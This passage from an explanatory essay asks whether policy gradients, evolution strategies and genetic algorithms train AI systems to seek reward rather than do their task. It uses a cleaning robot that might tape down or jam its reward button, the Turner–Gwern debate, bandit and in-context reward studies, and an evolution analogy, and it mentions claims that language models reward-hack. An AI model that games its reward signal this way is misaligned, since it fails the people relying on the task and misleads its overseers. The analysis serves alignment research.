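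PPO limits how much an action's probability can change in one round, usually to around 20%. Beyond that limit, a higher return adds no reinforcement. Redwood Research notes that a pattern aimed at extremely high returns could then lose to one aimed directly at being reinforced.

The cut-off in a genetic algorithm can have a similar effect. Imagine a thousand robots, half of which try to jam the button. Each of these jammers has a 1% chance of getting 10,000 presses and otherwise gets none, for an average of 100. The other half tidy up and reliably get 5. About five jammers will succeed and take five of the 20 parental places, leaving 15 for the tidy robots. The jammers' share of the population falls from a half to about a quarter in one generation, although their average return is 20 times higher. Evolution strategies that use raw returns would move towards the jammers instead. A method that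 "selects for return" can therefore select against a robot that maximizes its expected reward.

### When a general motive beats local skill

Turner remarked in 2022 that thoughts about reward might be useful across many tasks. *Physics of RL*, an essay from 2026, develops a similar idea into a small mathematical model. It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking, meaning that the system reasons about getting reward and acts on it, or not. If the system is reward-seeking with probability p, then:

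```
expected reward = p × A + (1 − p) × B
```

A is the average reward from reward-seeking attempts. B is the average reward from the rest, which the essay calls local skill. Both p and B can improve with training, and each moves along a logistic curve like the one in the two-signal example. If training follows the gradient and both learn equally easily, the pushes on their underlying parameters are:

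```
push towards reward-seeking  =  p × (1 − p) × (A − B)
push towards local skill     =  (1 − p) × B × (1 − B)
```

Suppose reward-seeking is rare but effective, with p at 0.01, A fixed at 0.9 and B starting at 0.6. The push towards reward-seeking is about 0.003, and the push towards local skill is about 0.24, or 80 times larger. By the time local skill also reaches 0.9, reward-seeking has risen only from 1% to 1.01% of attempts. This is gradient starvation again, because the robot got better at the task before the advantage of reward-seeking had much effect.

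Suppose a model trains on many tasks at once, and learning to seek reward in one task carries over completely to all the others, while local skill doesn't carry over at all. The push towards reward-seeking is then multiplied by the number of tasks. With 50 tasks, reward-seeking reaches only 2.4% of attempts by the time local skill catches up, but with 100 tasks it takes over almost completely. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, it needs roughly ten times as many tasks to take over. *Physics of RL* finds the same kind of trade-off and hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

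These numbers depend on the generous assumptions that reward-seeking starts with an advantage in skill and transfers perfectly. The model also treats reward-seeking as either present or absent in each attempt, and assumes that getting better at the task doesn't make reward-seeking attempts more successful. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that such assumptions are unrealistic, and proposes testing the model on small language models before anyone develops it much further. It also notes that a system could in principle memorize good actions for every training environment and so never need to think about reward, but it reports that reward-seeking reasoning has emerged in practice.

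In this model, the amount of variety that reward-seeking needs depends heavily on the initial value of p. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses another simple model to study starting points and illustrates "rich-get-richer dynamics", among other effects. For a language model already trained on text about AIs chasing reward, p may not be tiny when reinforcement learning begins.

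### What changing the algorithm would change

The argument from return gives little reason to think that policy gradients are a special case. They push towards higher expected return, and a later derivation will show that evolution strategies do too. Turner described the plain policy gradient as the closest thing he knew to "doing gradient ascent in the reward landscape". So anyone who expects selection on return to produce reward-seekers should expect them from REINFORCE or PPO as well as from evolutionary methods.

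The answer from correlates doesn't depend on policy gradients either. If every robot in a population scores 1, a genetic algorithm gives no more advantage than PPO does to the one that wants the press. If there are regular gaps between reward and success at the task, both methods tend to favour behaviour that follows the reward. On this view, whether the method changes actions or whole policies matters less than whether these gaps exist and how widely a motive helps to exploit them.

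The algorithm can still make a large difference to how quickly reward-seeking spreads. In the example above, reward-seeking began as 1% of one network's attempts and barely grew on a single task. Suppose instead that a genetic algorithm is applied to a thousand robots, and that ten of them are reward-seekers who outscore all the rest. Those ten take half of the 20 parental places, so about half of the next generation are reward-seekers before mutation. But the genetic algorithm can only copy reward-seekers that already exist.

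## The argument that what matters is the learned system, not the training rule

A robot that plans could choose to press the button even if no robot had ever pressed it. Training can't reinforce actions a system never tries, but this robot can use a model of the room to predict the results of actions before trying them. Suppose it scores each result by how many button presses it expects. It compares tidying up with taping the button down, finds that the tape scores higher, and goes to get the tape.

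Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks that whether a system optimizes reward depends on whether it plans or learns while it runs, and that any training method can produce a system that does either. He therefore objects to the note limiting Turner's essay to model-free policy gradients. In his view, the claim fails even for those methods, because PPO or REINFORCE can train a network that contains its own planner.

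Turner replied to Gwern that the essay analysed only the model-free case, but that he hadn't meant to limit its lesson to that case.

### Planners that search for a high score

Turner agrees with Gwern that a system optimizes reward if most of its power comes from an explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. They disagree about AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. AlphaZero looks ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the result. Most lines stop earlier, and a neural network estimates who will win from that position. The program averages the results and estimates from the lines that follow each move, and favours moves with high averages.

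Turner thinks the whole program may be pursuing something that went along with reward in past games, such as winning, capturing pieces or "something stranger", because the network learned its estimates from those games. Gwern replies that the network is only a cache for the search, and that with enough time the search would reach the end of every line and replace the estimates with true results. He also points out that Go programs of this kind give up territory to make the win safer when they are ahead and take big risks when they are behind, because the search chooses moves by a score that counts wins, not margins.

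The amount of search affects whether the program pursues a new reward. Suppose that after training, someone reverses the scoring rule without changing the network, so that a loss scores 1 and a win scores 0. One move leads to wins, and the network still values the positions after it at 0.9. Another leads to losses, and the network values the positions after it at 0.1. If the search plays 10% of the lines to the end of the game, the winning move averages 0.81 and the losing move 0.19, so the program still plays to win. If it plays out 60%, the averages are 0.36 and 0.64, and the program plays to lose. The program switches at about 44%. Gwern is right about a search with unlimited time, but Turner has a point about one that stops early and relies on its network.

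The behaviour of Go programs is good evidence that they don't aim only for territory or captured pieces. But winning is both the task and the source of reward in Go, so their behaviour can't show which of the two they aim for. AlphaZero's model also contains only the board and the pieces, so no amount of search would find a plan to tamper with the computer that records its score. The cleaning robot's model includes the button, so its plans depend heavily on whether its planner scores imagined button presses or imagined trash in the bin.

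Gwern adds that the outer training method doesn't change this. An engineer could tune AlphaZero's settings with population-based training, or even train its parameters with evolution strategies, and it would still plan for the result that its scoring rule rewards. This is true as long as the engineers keep the scoring rule fixed. If training can also change what the planner scores, we again have to ask which motives training favours.

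A commenter called faul_sname doubted that training would often favour planners. He or she argued that planning does better only if the system's model is accurate enough, nothing in the environment exploits its errors, and no simpler policy does as well with the same computation. Gwern answered that simple policies suffer from errors and exploitation too, while a planner can change course before it has lost any reward. But faul_sname's last condition does limit when training would favour planners. In a room that never changes, a habit takes less computation than planning, and Gwern himself says that it often makes sense to compress a planner that needs a lot of computation into habits that need little.

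Seth Herd, who studied human decision-making as a cognitive neuroscientist, thinks that any AI capable enough to worry about will plan. He expects such systems to pursue reward more strictly than people do, unless their designers take great care to prevent it. He says his answer rests on theory, not experiments. Most people say they would refuse a machine that gave them endless wonderful experiences. Herd thinks they would refuse because they imagine their family suffering, which lowers the reward they predict. But someone who plans using learned feelings about their family is close to the kind of agent Turner expects training to produce.

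Steven Byrnes, who also thinks about model-based designs, has complained that even experts talk "sloppily", as if reinforcement learning agents made plans to maximize future reward. A planner needs some way to score its plans, but it can use a learned standard of what is good that isn't about reward.

### A bandit that swaps its arms

Gwern's main example is a system with no built-in planner that plays a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem named after slot machines. On each turn, the system pulls the left or right arm, and one arm gives more reward than the other.

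The first network takes no inputs. REINFORCE trains it while the left arm gives the reward, until it chooses left 99% of the time. Then training stops and the arms swap rewards. The network keeps choosing left and gets almost no reward. Even if training resumes, it changes slowly, because it has to pull the right arm before REINFORCE can reinforce that choice. If the right arm always gives a reward of 1 and the left arm 0, then with a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, it takes roughly 1,100 pulls before the network is equally likely to choose either arm. Gwern agrees that reward is not the optimization target of this network.

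The second network is recurrent, so it carries an internal state from one pull to the next. It also receives its past rewards as input. REINFORCE trains it in the same way, but for the example to work, the arms have to swap during training too. When the arms swap again after training stops, the network picks the wrong arm perhaps five times and then abruptly switches to the other one, even though its parameters haven't changed.

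A network that weighs the evidence well should change arms after about five failures in a row. Suppose the better arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse arm 20%, with a one in a thousand chance that they swap before each pull. A failure on the arm that had been better is then four times as likely if the arms have swapped. After a long run of successes followed by four failures, the odds of a swap are about 0.4 to 1. After a fifth failure they rise to about 1.7 to 1, so the other arm is now more likely to be the better one.

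Gwern thinks REINFORCE has here produced a model-based algorithm that does optimize reward. He concludes that we can't infer "the systems this algorithm trains don't optimize reward" from "this algorithm doesn't optimize reward". He expects evolution strategies to produce the same kind of network, and mentions human evolution as another case.

The logical point is sound, and it counts against any argument that relies only on the form of the policy gradient. But the second network differs from the first in its inputs as well as its memory. It receives its own rewards as input, while Turner's account of reward as a multiplier assumes that the network doesn't. Engineers don't have to supply this input on purpose, though, since a robot whose camera shows the person's hand on the button gets much the same information.

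### Networks that learn to learn

Researchers have built networks like the second one through meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a network to become a learner itself. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small recurrent network with advantage actor-critic, a policy-gradient method that compares returns with a learned estimate. In each episode, the network had 100 pulls on two arms, whose chances of giving a reward were newly drawn at random. Its inputs were its last choice, its last reward and the number of the pull.

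After 20,000 episodes, the researchers froze the parameters and tested the network on 300 new episodes. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed bandit algorithms, and somewhat more than the optimal method for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward input, the network did no better than chance. The results are averages over the best five of 100 training settings, so they show that policy gradients can produce an inner learner, but not how often they do.

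A different task had eleven arms and only five pulls. One arm paid 5 and nine paid 1. The last arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm paid 5. The trained network pulled this last arm first, then the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other arms one by one until one paid 5 would have averaged 11. So the network gave up immediate reward for information, which it used on later pulls without further training.

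Wang and colleagues also tested something close to Gwern's swap. The arms' reward probabilities changed during an episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network did better than a standard learning rule with the best fixed learning rate, and its choices were consistent with a higher learning rate when the probabilities changed quickly.

In another test, the network chose between two actions. Each usually led to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and one state gave rewards far more often. When an action led to its less likely state and a reward followed, the network tended to choose the other action next time, since that was the more reliable way back to the same state. Neuroscientists usually take this pattern as a sign of planning, although Wang and colleagues note that other interpretations exist. *RL²* (2016) used the same general approach, and its trained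 network performed nearly as well as human-designed algorithms on new bandit problems.

It is less clear what such a network has learned. Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, suggest that its internal state is a belief about which training task it is facing. They used a bandit in which one arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. A recurrent network guessed on the first of ten pulls and then chose correctly, for an average total reward of 9.5. They then trained a second agent, erasing its memory after every pull but telling it, from the second pull onwards, which arm gave the reward. This agent could not run a learning algorithm, yet it behaved the same way and also averaged 9.5.

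On this view, the network treats reward as a clue to which situation it is in, and it already has a suitable response for each one. That would explain an earlier result that Alver and Precup cite, in which a simulated ant trained in this way to run forwards couldn't adapt to running backwards. A general desire for reward should help the ant with a new direction, at least if it could learn to move that way, whereas a belief about which familiar task it is facing would not. But the bandit and the simple corridor that Alver and Precup tested had only two possible tasks each, and with two tasks, a belief about the task differs little from a learning algorithm. Inner learners trained on much more varied tasks may be more general.

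These experiments suggest when to expect an inner learner, and the conditions don't include training with policy gradients. The network needs some form of memory and a way to observe reward, and what earns reward has to change often enough during training that no fixed behavior works well.

### Language models that see their rewards

Language models have a kind of memory, because they can read their earlier attempts in the prompt. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, showed models with frozen weights their previous answers, each with a numerical reward, and asked them to try again. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to combine four numbers to make 24. After 50 attempts, it had solved 90% of the problems at least once, compared with 49% when taking the best of many independent answers. The rewards were the model's own ratings of its steps, not the true results. Performance fell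 without the rewards.

The prompt also included instructions for using this information. In the most successful version, the instructions alternated between giving an answer unlike the earlier ones and giving the best answer the model could build from those with high rewards. This shows that a language model can use a reward signal when asked, but not that it would pursue one unasked, which is what Turner's prediction is about.

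Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, asked whether models were learning from the rewards at all. They kept the earlier attempts in the prompt but reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or left them out. On two programming benchmarks and a set of simulated science tasks, the model improved by nearly as much in every case. When they tested six models with fixed sets of earlier attempts, only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem improved and did better with true rewards than with both random and reversed ones. Another 133 improved without needing true rewards, and 213 didn't improve. (Ties counted as not needing true rewards, so the 14 may understate the effect on easy problems.)

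Including an attempt in the prompt had more effect than changing its reward. With no earlier attempts in the prompt, one model reproduced its worst program in 0.7% of samples. When the prompt included that program, labelled with its low reward, the rate rose to 2.5%. Moving the best program to the end of the list raised its reproduction rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, a much larger change than any from altering rewards.

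Kwon and colleagues tested small and mid-sized models, none of which were trained specifically to learn from rewards in the prompt. Larger models might respond more to rewards. Still, reversing the rewards is a stricter test than removing them, and the results suggest that some apparent learning from reward is imitation.

Results on bandits are also mixed. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested something very like Gwern's example on Centaur, a language model intended to simulate people in psychology experiments. It reports that when the better arm changed from one side to the other after 50 pulls, Centaur's response was weak and variable, and in some runs it never switched. Centaur's training data had included a similar task. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) describes models that almost always chose the first option on the first pull and tended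 to stick with it after early wins, although both options gave rewards equally often.

Gwern has claimed that reward is the optimization target of language models, and that this is why Anthropic's Claude models "reward-hack". These results give that claim little support. Turner would classify most such behaviour as specification gaming.

### Telling a clue from a goal

A bandit has no task apart from getting reward, so a network never has to choose between the task and the reward. Even a network that adapts perfectly therefore can't satisfy Turner's definition there.

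To test the difference, we can give the robot two bins. The bin the person wants used varies from day to day, and the robot can find out which it is only by seeing whether the button goes down. After enough training, the robot changes bins when the presses stop. It might be following a simple rule (stay while the presses continue, otherwise change), using presses as a clue to which bin the person wants, or planning to get presses. Gwern notes that a one-line rule like the first could replace his recurrent network on the bandit.

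| Test, with the parameters frozen | Follows the rule | Wants the trash in the right bin | Plans to get presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person changes bins, and the presses follow | Changes bins | Changes bins | Changes bins |
| The robot learns that a fault now makes the button go down only for the wrong bin | Wrong bin | Right bin | Wrong bin |
| The robot sees somebody work the button with a lever, then finds the lever within reach | Ignores the lever | Ignores the lever | Pulls the lever |

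The meta-reinforcement-learning experiments resemble the first test, which can't distinguish between the three robots. The experiment by Kwon and colleagues, which reversed the rewards, is closer to the second. A model that pursued the displayed number should have written programs that failed, because those now had the highest scores. Instead, the models still wrote better programs than they did when shown no earlier attempts. But the prompt described the numbers as success rates on tests, so a model had no particular reason to regard them as its own reward. It could have treated them as mistaken information about the task, or largely ignored them.

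If the robot has never received a press for pulling the lever, neither habit nor a belief about the bins can explain why it pulls it. A single pull could be curiosity, so to show that it is seeking presses, the robot would have to keep choosing the lever even when that meant leaving trash on the floor. If it ignores the lever, it may not have understood what the lever does. The researchers could check by connecting the same lever to the lid of a bin. A robot that pulls the lever to open the lid, but never to work the button, understands levers and isn't seeking presses.

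## Natural selection as a test case for selection on a total score

Natural selection is the closest thing in nature to a genetic algorithm. Some organisms leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit their parents' genes with a few random changes. As with the bred robots, selection depends on the total over a whole life, and single actions get no separate credit. If selection on a total score reliably produced creatures that pursue the score, we would expect animals to pursue genetic success, especially people, who can plan for it.

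### Turner's counterexample

The usual measure of genetic success in this debate is inclusive genetic fitness. A gene can spread through its carrier's own offspring (direct fitness), or by making its carrier help others who have the same gene (indirect fitness). Inclusive fitness is the sum of the two. Suppose a rare gene makes a bird raise one chick fewer, but help her full sister raise three more. The missing chick would have had a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, and each extra chick has a 1/4 chance. On average the gene loses half a copy and gains three quarters of a copy, so it spreads.

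In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner objects that the selection argument "would prove too much", because evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that optimize it. So selecting agents on X doesn't imply that we get an agent that optimizes X, whether X is fitness or reward. Turner adds that even if reinforcement learning did produce reward optimizers, this argument would be too weak to show it.

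We can check his claim about people with a version of his own test, which separates reward from the task. A man who donates sperm can have dozens of children without raising any of them, yet most men who could donate don't. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* gives a starker example, in which somebody offers to kill you and replace you with an entity that uses your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. An optimizer of genetic fitness would gladly accept. In another of the essay's examples, your children move from biology to silicon and so no longer have genomes, and the question is whether you would object that this destroyed nearly everything valuable about them.

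A single counterexample refutes the claim that selection on a total score guarantees an optimizer of that score, but it doesn't show that such optimizers are rare. To show that, we need to know why evolution failed to produce fitness optimizers, and whether the same reasons apply to a genetic algorithm that trains a neural network. The answer may depend on whether the network starts with random parameters or is a pretrained language model.

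### Whether evolution selects for fitness at all

Kaj Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that "evolution optimized humans for fitness" is a misleading shorthand. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour, which depends on a gene with a light and a dark version. Each moth has two copies of the gene, and 60% of the copies in a population of 100 moths are light. He lets all 36 moths with two light copies breed, along with 36 of the 48 that have one of each and 8 of the 16 that have two dark copies. Each chosen moth passes on 100 copies:

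```
light:  120 copies become 36×100 + 36×50 = 5,400    fitness = 5,400 / 120 = 45
dark:    80 copies become 36×50 + 8×100  = 2,600    fitness = 2,600 / 80  = 32.5
```

The share of light copies rises to 67.5%. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say he was breeding the moths for fitness. He was breeding them for lightness, and the two fitness values measure how strongly he favoured it. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports him. It compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can be understood as measuring the intensity of selection. Biologists can therefore state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

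In nature, the traits under selection also keep changing. When factories blackened English cities, dark moths spread because they were harder for birds to see, and when the pollution fell, light moths took over again. Some bacteria produce a toxin along with an antidote to it. The toxin helps them while their rivals are vulnerable, but once every survivor is immune, making it wastes energy and selection removes it. The antidote then becomes useless and disappears too, which makes the toxin useful again.

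Sotala concludes that evolution selected people for many separate desires, such as wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and that people mostly still act on these. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had or wanted them. He rejects the claim that modern human behaviour has completely diverged from what evolution selected for. But he accepts that once a process has created a desire, the desire can keep operating in circumstances where it no longer serves its original purpose, and Turner needs only this weaker claim.

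A commenter on Sotala's essay made the same argument about reinforcement learning, that reward measures the strength of an update and is not its target. This fits REINFORCE well, where the return is only a multiplier, but it fits a genetic algorithm less well. There, the number of copies a robot leaves corresponds to fitness, while the presses determine which robots breed, as the breeder's eye does. In Sotala's terms, the breeders select robots for getting presses just as he selects moths for being light. Evolution's failure to produce creatures that pursue fitness would then be evidence against getting robots that want to be copied, but much weaker evidence about robots that want presses.

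Sotala thinks that a fixed criterion makes AI training different from evolution, and that a trained AI should therefore be more likely to do what its designers selected it for. But getting presses is more like surviving than like having a light colour. A critic who replied to Sotala's essay pointed out that a breeder chooses the colour, and that determines fitness, whereas in nature the environment determines which colours survive. The robot breeders fix the score, but the room and the person determine which behaviour earns it. Selecting steadily for presses should produce robots that get presses, but they may not want presses, just as a moth bred to be light doesn't want to be light.

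Changing conditions might even favour a general motive. Another commenter observed that animals selected for long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat are also selected, throughout, for "long fur if it is cold, otherwise short fur". In principle, we could write the pursuit of fitness as one enormous conditional strategy, which selection would favour in every environment. A fixed score removes the changing targets that Sotala blames, but a single unchanging room also removes the variety that would make a general motive useful. His argument therefore gives little reason to raise or lower the estimate for a genetic algorithm, whether for a random network or a pretrained model.

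### Learning within a lifetime

Turner's second argument from people is that humans are probably reinforcement learners in the relevant respects, yet most of them don't care mainly about their brain's reward signal. Christiano considered this weak evidence, because he thinks processes in the brain other than the search for high-reward behaviour have a massive effect on people's goals. The fear of death and the desire for one's children to succeed don't look to him like products of reinforcement learning on an inner reward. Byrnes answered that a model-based reinforcement learning program also contains a predictive model and many other parts, and we still call it a reinforcement learning agent. He believes the brain works roughly like this, but calls the idea a conjecture.

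If Christiano is right, people are weaker evidence about policy gradients than Turner hoped. But his objection concerns reward inside the brain, and natural selection built the rest of the brain as well. When Byrnes asked Christiano why he had brought up inclusive genetic fitness, he replied that Turner had used it, and that it seemed "a much stronger argument" for Turner's position. Christiano's objection hardly changes the estimate for a genetic algorithm, whichever network it starts from.

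Pope's objection applies directly to natural selection. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) mainly argues against the expectation that AI capabilities will suddenly leap ahead of our ability to control them, but part of the argument is about motives. Pope describes evolution as two nested processes. An animal learns throughout its life, and what it learns is lost when it dies, except for what it passes on through culture. Natural selection then slightly changes the mix of genes from which the next generation starts. Assuming two updates per second for 20 years, Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step of evolution.

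According to Pope, those updates train the brain to predict what it senses and to satisfy its reward circuits, and neither objective includes genetic fitness. It is therefore unsurprising that people don't pursue fitness, since the process that formed their motives never trained them on it. To copy this arrangement, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner with an objective that leaves out the intended goal, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and never intervene in what it learned. Pope also argues that each modern person is a new training run on different data, and rejects the common picture of humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one.

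We can change the robot breeders' method to match, so that they choose only each robot's initial wiring and an internal reward, perhaps for touching trash. Each robot learns from its internal reward for a day while the breeders count its presses. The breeders then erase everything the robots have learned and copy the original designs of the high scorers. They could favour a desire for presses only indirectly, by happening on an internal reward that teaches it. The genetic algorithm that Such and colleagues used can favour that desire directly, because a robot's offspring inherit the parameters that control its behaviour. If a robot wants presses, its offspring start out wanting them too, unless mutation interferes.

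Pope's objection therefore raises the estimate for both kinds of network, but by different amounts. A random network starts with no motive for selection to pass on. Random changes have to produce one in a network that has no concepts yet and doesn't go through the lifetime of learning that gives an animal its concepts. A pretrained model starts with those concepts, so direct inheritance makes a bigger difference for it.

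CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, asked why people compare the two, given that natural selection shaped the brain's architecture and learning rules, while gradient descent is itself a learning rule. Byrnes agreed that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, but noted that others, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, give learning within a lifetime a smaller role. If they are right, our genes specify more of our motives, natural selection is more like a direct search over parameters, and Turner's example is stronger evidence than Pope allows. Byrnes also thinks evolution is still a good illustration of the minimal point that a model trained on a reward function need not have the explicit goal of maximizing it, or even represent it.

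Charlie Steiner, answering the same question, suggested that evolution might be the better analogy for future systems that do a lot of meta-learning. The recurrent bandit networks trained by Wang and colleagues are an early example, but they received as input the same reward that their training maximized. No animal receives a measure of its inclusive fitness, which would have to include gene copies in its nieces and cousins. If a genetic algorithm bred networks that received their own reward as input, the inner learner would have direct access to the score. The fact that evolution didn't produce fitness optimizers is therefore weaker evidence about networks like these, even if they begin with random parameters.

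### A concept that selection could use

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out another difference. Directing human motives straight at inclusive genetic fitness "wasn't even an option for natural selection", whereas current AIs have human-like concepts from a very early stage. The essay argues that having concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early makes them more likely to shape an AI's motives. The same reasoning applies to a concept of reward.

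A commenter on Sotala's essay explains why evolution didn't add a concept of fitness. A dragonfly's brain is too small to understand fitness, and a brain large enough to do so would need more space and energy than a dragonfly's way of life allows. Selection for fitness therefore includes selection against the space and energy that thinking about fitness requires. The commenter suspects that for most of our evolution, even a human who deliberately tried to maximize fitness would have done worse than one with good instincts, because there were too many ways to get the reasoning wrong.

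A network with a fixed size of four million parameters takes the same computation to run whatever it computes, so selection doesn't penalize a robot for using energy to think about buttons. Selection may still penalize mistakes. A robot with a crude model of what makes the person press the button would probably do better with a habit of picking up trash.

A randomly initialized network is otherwise much like the dragonfly, because it has no concept of reward that selection could attach a motive to. But the button is a visible object a few feet away, so the network could develop a concept of it much more easily than an animal could develop a concept of gene copies. That is a reason to raise the estimate a little above what evolution suggests, though Turner's example still mostly holds.

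The argument is much weaker for a pretrained language model. The model already has a concept of reward, so a random change would only have to link it to action. This raises the estimate, perhaps by a lot. But the model also has concepts of the task, of honesty and of what the user wants, and selection could attach motives to any of those. Which concept selection favours depends on how often they lead to different scores, and we can't learn that from the history of life.

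Human evolution doesn't yet test this case, because people have had the concept of inclusive fitness only since W. D. Hamilton published the theory in 1964, two or three generations ago. Even if selection strongly favoured people who pursue fitness for its own sake, we wouldn't expect to see many of them yet. If one person in 10,000 had begun to do so in 1964, had twice as many children as everyone else, and passed the motive on to all of them, about eight people in 10,000 would have it after three generations.

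A genetic algorithm can act much faster. Ignoring mutation, a single reward-seeker among the thousand robots would take over the population within two generations if its offspring also outscored the rest. This requires a gap between the reward and the task that the other robots can't exploit. Evolution offers no precedent for how such selection would affect a pretrained model, because no species has spent hundreds of generations under selection while its members understood what fitness was.

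## Whether policy gradients and evolution strategies follow the same gradient

REINFORCE and evolution strategies (ES) both move a single set of parameters in the direction that seems to raise the return. REINFORCE estimates that direction from random actions, and ES estimates it from randomly changed copies of the policy. If both estimate the same gradient, the intuition about robots bred for button presses doesn't apply to ES, and we should expect ES to affect a robot's motives much as REINFORCE does.

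### One identity used twice

Let θ be the policy's parameters, τ an episode, R(τ) its return and P_θ(τ) the probability that the policy produces that episode. The expected return is:

```
J(θ) = Σ_τ  P_θ(τ) · R(τ)
```

The gradient ∇J(θ) lists how steeply J rises with each parameter. We can't compute it directly, because the sum runs over every possible episode. But the slope of a logarithm, ∇ log P, equals ∇P / P, so we can replace ∇P with P · ∇ log P:

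```
∇J(θ) = Σ_τ  P_θ(τ) · R(τ) · ∇ log P_θ(τ)
      = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]
```

E is the average over episodes that the policy generates, so a program can estimate it by running some. The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting situation, the policy's chance of each action, and the environment's chance of each response. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on θ. The others drop out:

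```
∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t  ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]
```

This is the average update from OpenAI's *Extra Material*. According to *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), all policy gradient algorithms build on a more general version, the policy gradient theorem. The theorem lets a program improve the robot without knowing how the room works.

For ES, let ε be a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise scale σ sets how far the copies spread. A copy has parameters θ + σε, and the average return over all possible copies is:

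```
J_σ(θ) = E[ J(θ + σε) ]
```

We can now treat the whole parameter list θ̃ = θ + σε as if it were an action. The probability of drawing it is proportional to exp(−|θ̃ − θ|² / 2σ²), and the slope of its logarithm is (θ̃ − θ) / σ², or ε / σ. The same identity then gives the ES update, in which R is the copy's return:

```
∇J_σ(θ) = E[ R · ε / σ ]
```

Salimans and colleagues present policy gradients as adding noise to actions and evolution strategies as adding noise to parameters. They describe J_σ as a blurred version of the original objective.

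If σ is small, J is nearly straight over the distance between copies, so J(θ + σε) is close to J(θ) + σ ε·∇J(θ). Multiply this by ε / σ and take the average. The J(θ) term vanishes because ε is negative as often as positive, and the other term leaves exactly ∇J(θ). Curvature adds an error of order σ². The ES gradient therefore approaches the policy gradient as σ shrinks, provided that J is smooth. (With deterministic policies J can jump, and then only the blurred version is sure to have a gradient.)

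We can also think of ES as taking a small step in a random direction and measuring how the return changes. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that subtracting the central policy's return from each copy's return changes the estimate only by a random amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows.

REINFORCE and evolution strategies (ES) can both use an episode's total return as their only information about reward. The claim that ES "selects on total return" is therefore equally true of REINFORCE, so it is not a reason to expect more reward-seeking from ES.

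### A robot with one parameter

Suppose the robot makes a single choice. With probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), it presses the reward button and gets a return of 2. Otherwise, it does the task and gets a return of 1. The expected return is 1 + p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p).

At θ = −4, p is about 0.018. Pressing contributes 0.018 × 2 × 0.982 to the policy gradient, and doing the task contributes 0.982 × 1 × (−0.018). The total is about 0.018, which slightly favours pressing.

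ES with σ = 1 averages that slope over a bell curve centred on −4. The slope is only 0.007 for copies near −5, but 0.045 for copies near −3. Numerical integration over the whole curve gives an average of 0.026, about 1.5 times the policy gradient.

| Central θ | Policy gradient | ES, σ = 0.1 | ES, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (p = 0.018) | 0.0177 | 0.0177 | 0.0263 |
| 0 (p = 0.5) | 0.2500 | 0.2494 | 0.2066 |

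Wide noise makes the slope steeper when the robot rarely presses the button and flatter when it presses the button half the time. Every number in the table is positive, so both methods train the robot to press the button, though at different speeds.

A tiny σ brings the expected ES update close to the policy gradient, but it also makes the estimate noisier, because the update divides by σ and so magnifies the effect of luck in each episode. At θ = −4, with a baseline of 1 subtracted from every return, the policy gradient needs about 55 episodes before the typical error of its estimate is as small as the slope itself. ES needs about 73 episodes with σ = 1 and about 5,800 with σ = 0.1. The comparison shifts towards ES in long episodes, because Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in REINFORCE grows with the number of actions while the noise in ES does not.

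### Robustness to parameter noise

With wide noise, J and J_σ can peak in different places. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with an artificial donut-shaped landscape, where scores are high on the ring and zero in the hole. ES with wide noise moved its central parameters into the hole, because most of the copies then landed on the ring. The copies' average score was high, but the central policy scored zero. With very narrow noise, ES stopped at the edge of the hole, as an ordinary gradient method did.

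They then tested whether this matters for real networks. They trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, using three methods: ES, the genetic algorithm from Such and colleagues, and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. From each method they took ten networks of about 167,000 parameters, all of which made the humanoid walk about equally well. They made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each network and compared the copies' median score with the original's. The ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others.

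More surprisingly, the TRPO networks were significantly more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even when the genetic algorithm's networks were tested only with the much smaller noise used in their training. If selecting whole policies produced a particular kind of network, we would expect the ES and genetic algorithm networks to resemble each other, but the policy-gradient networks fell between them in robustness.

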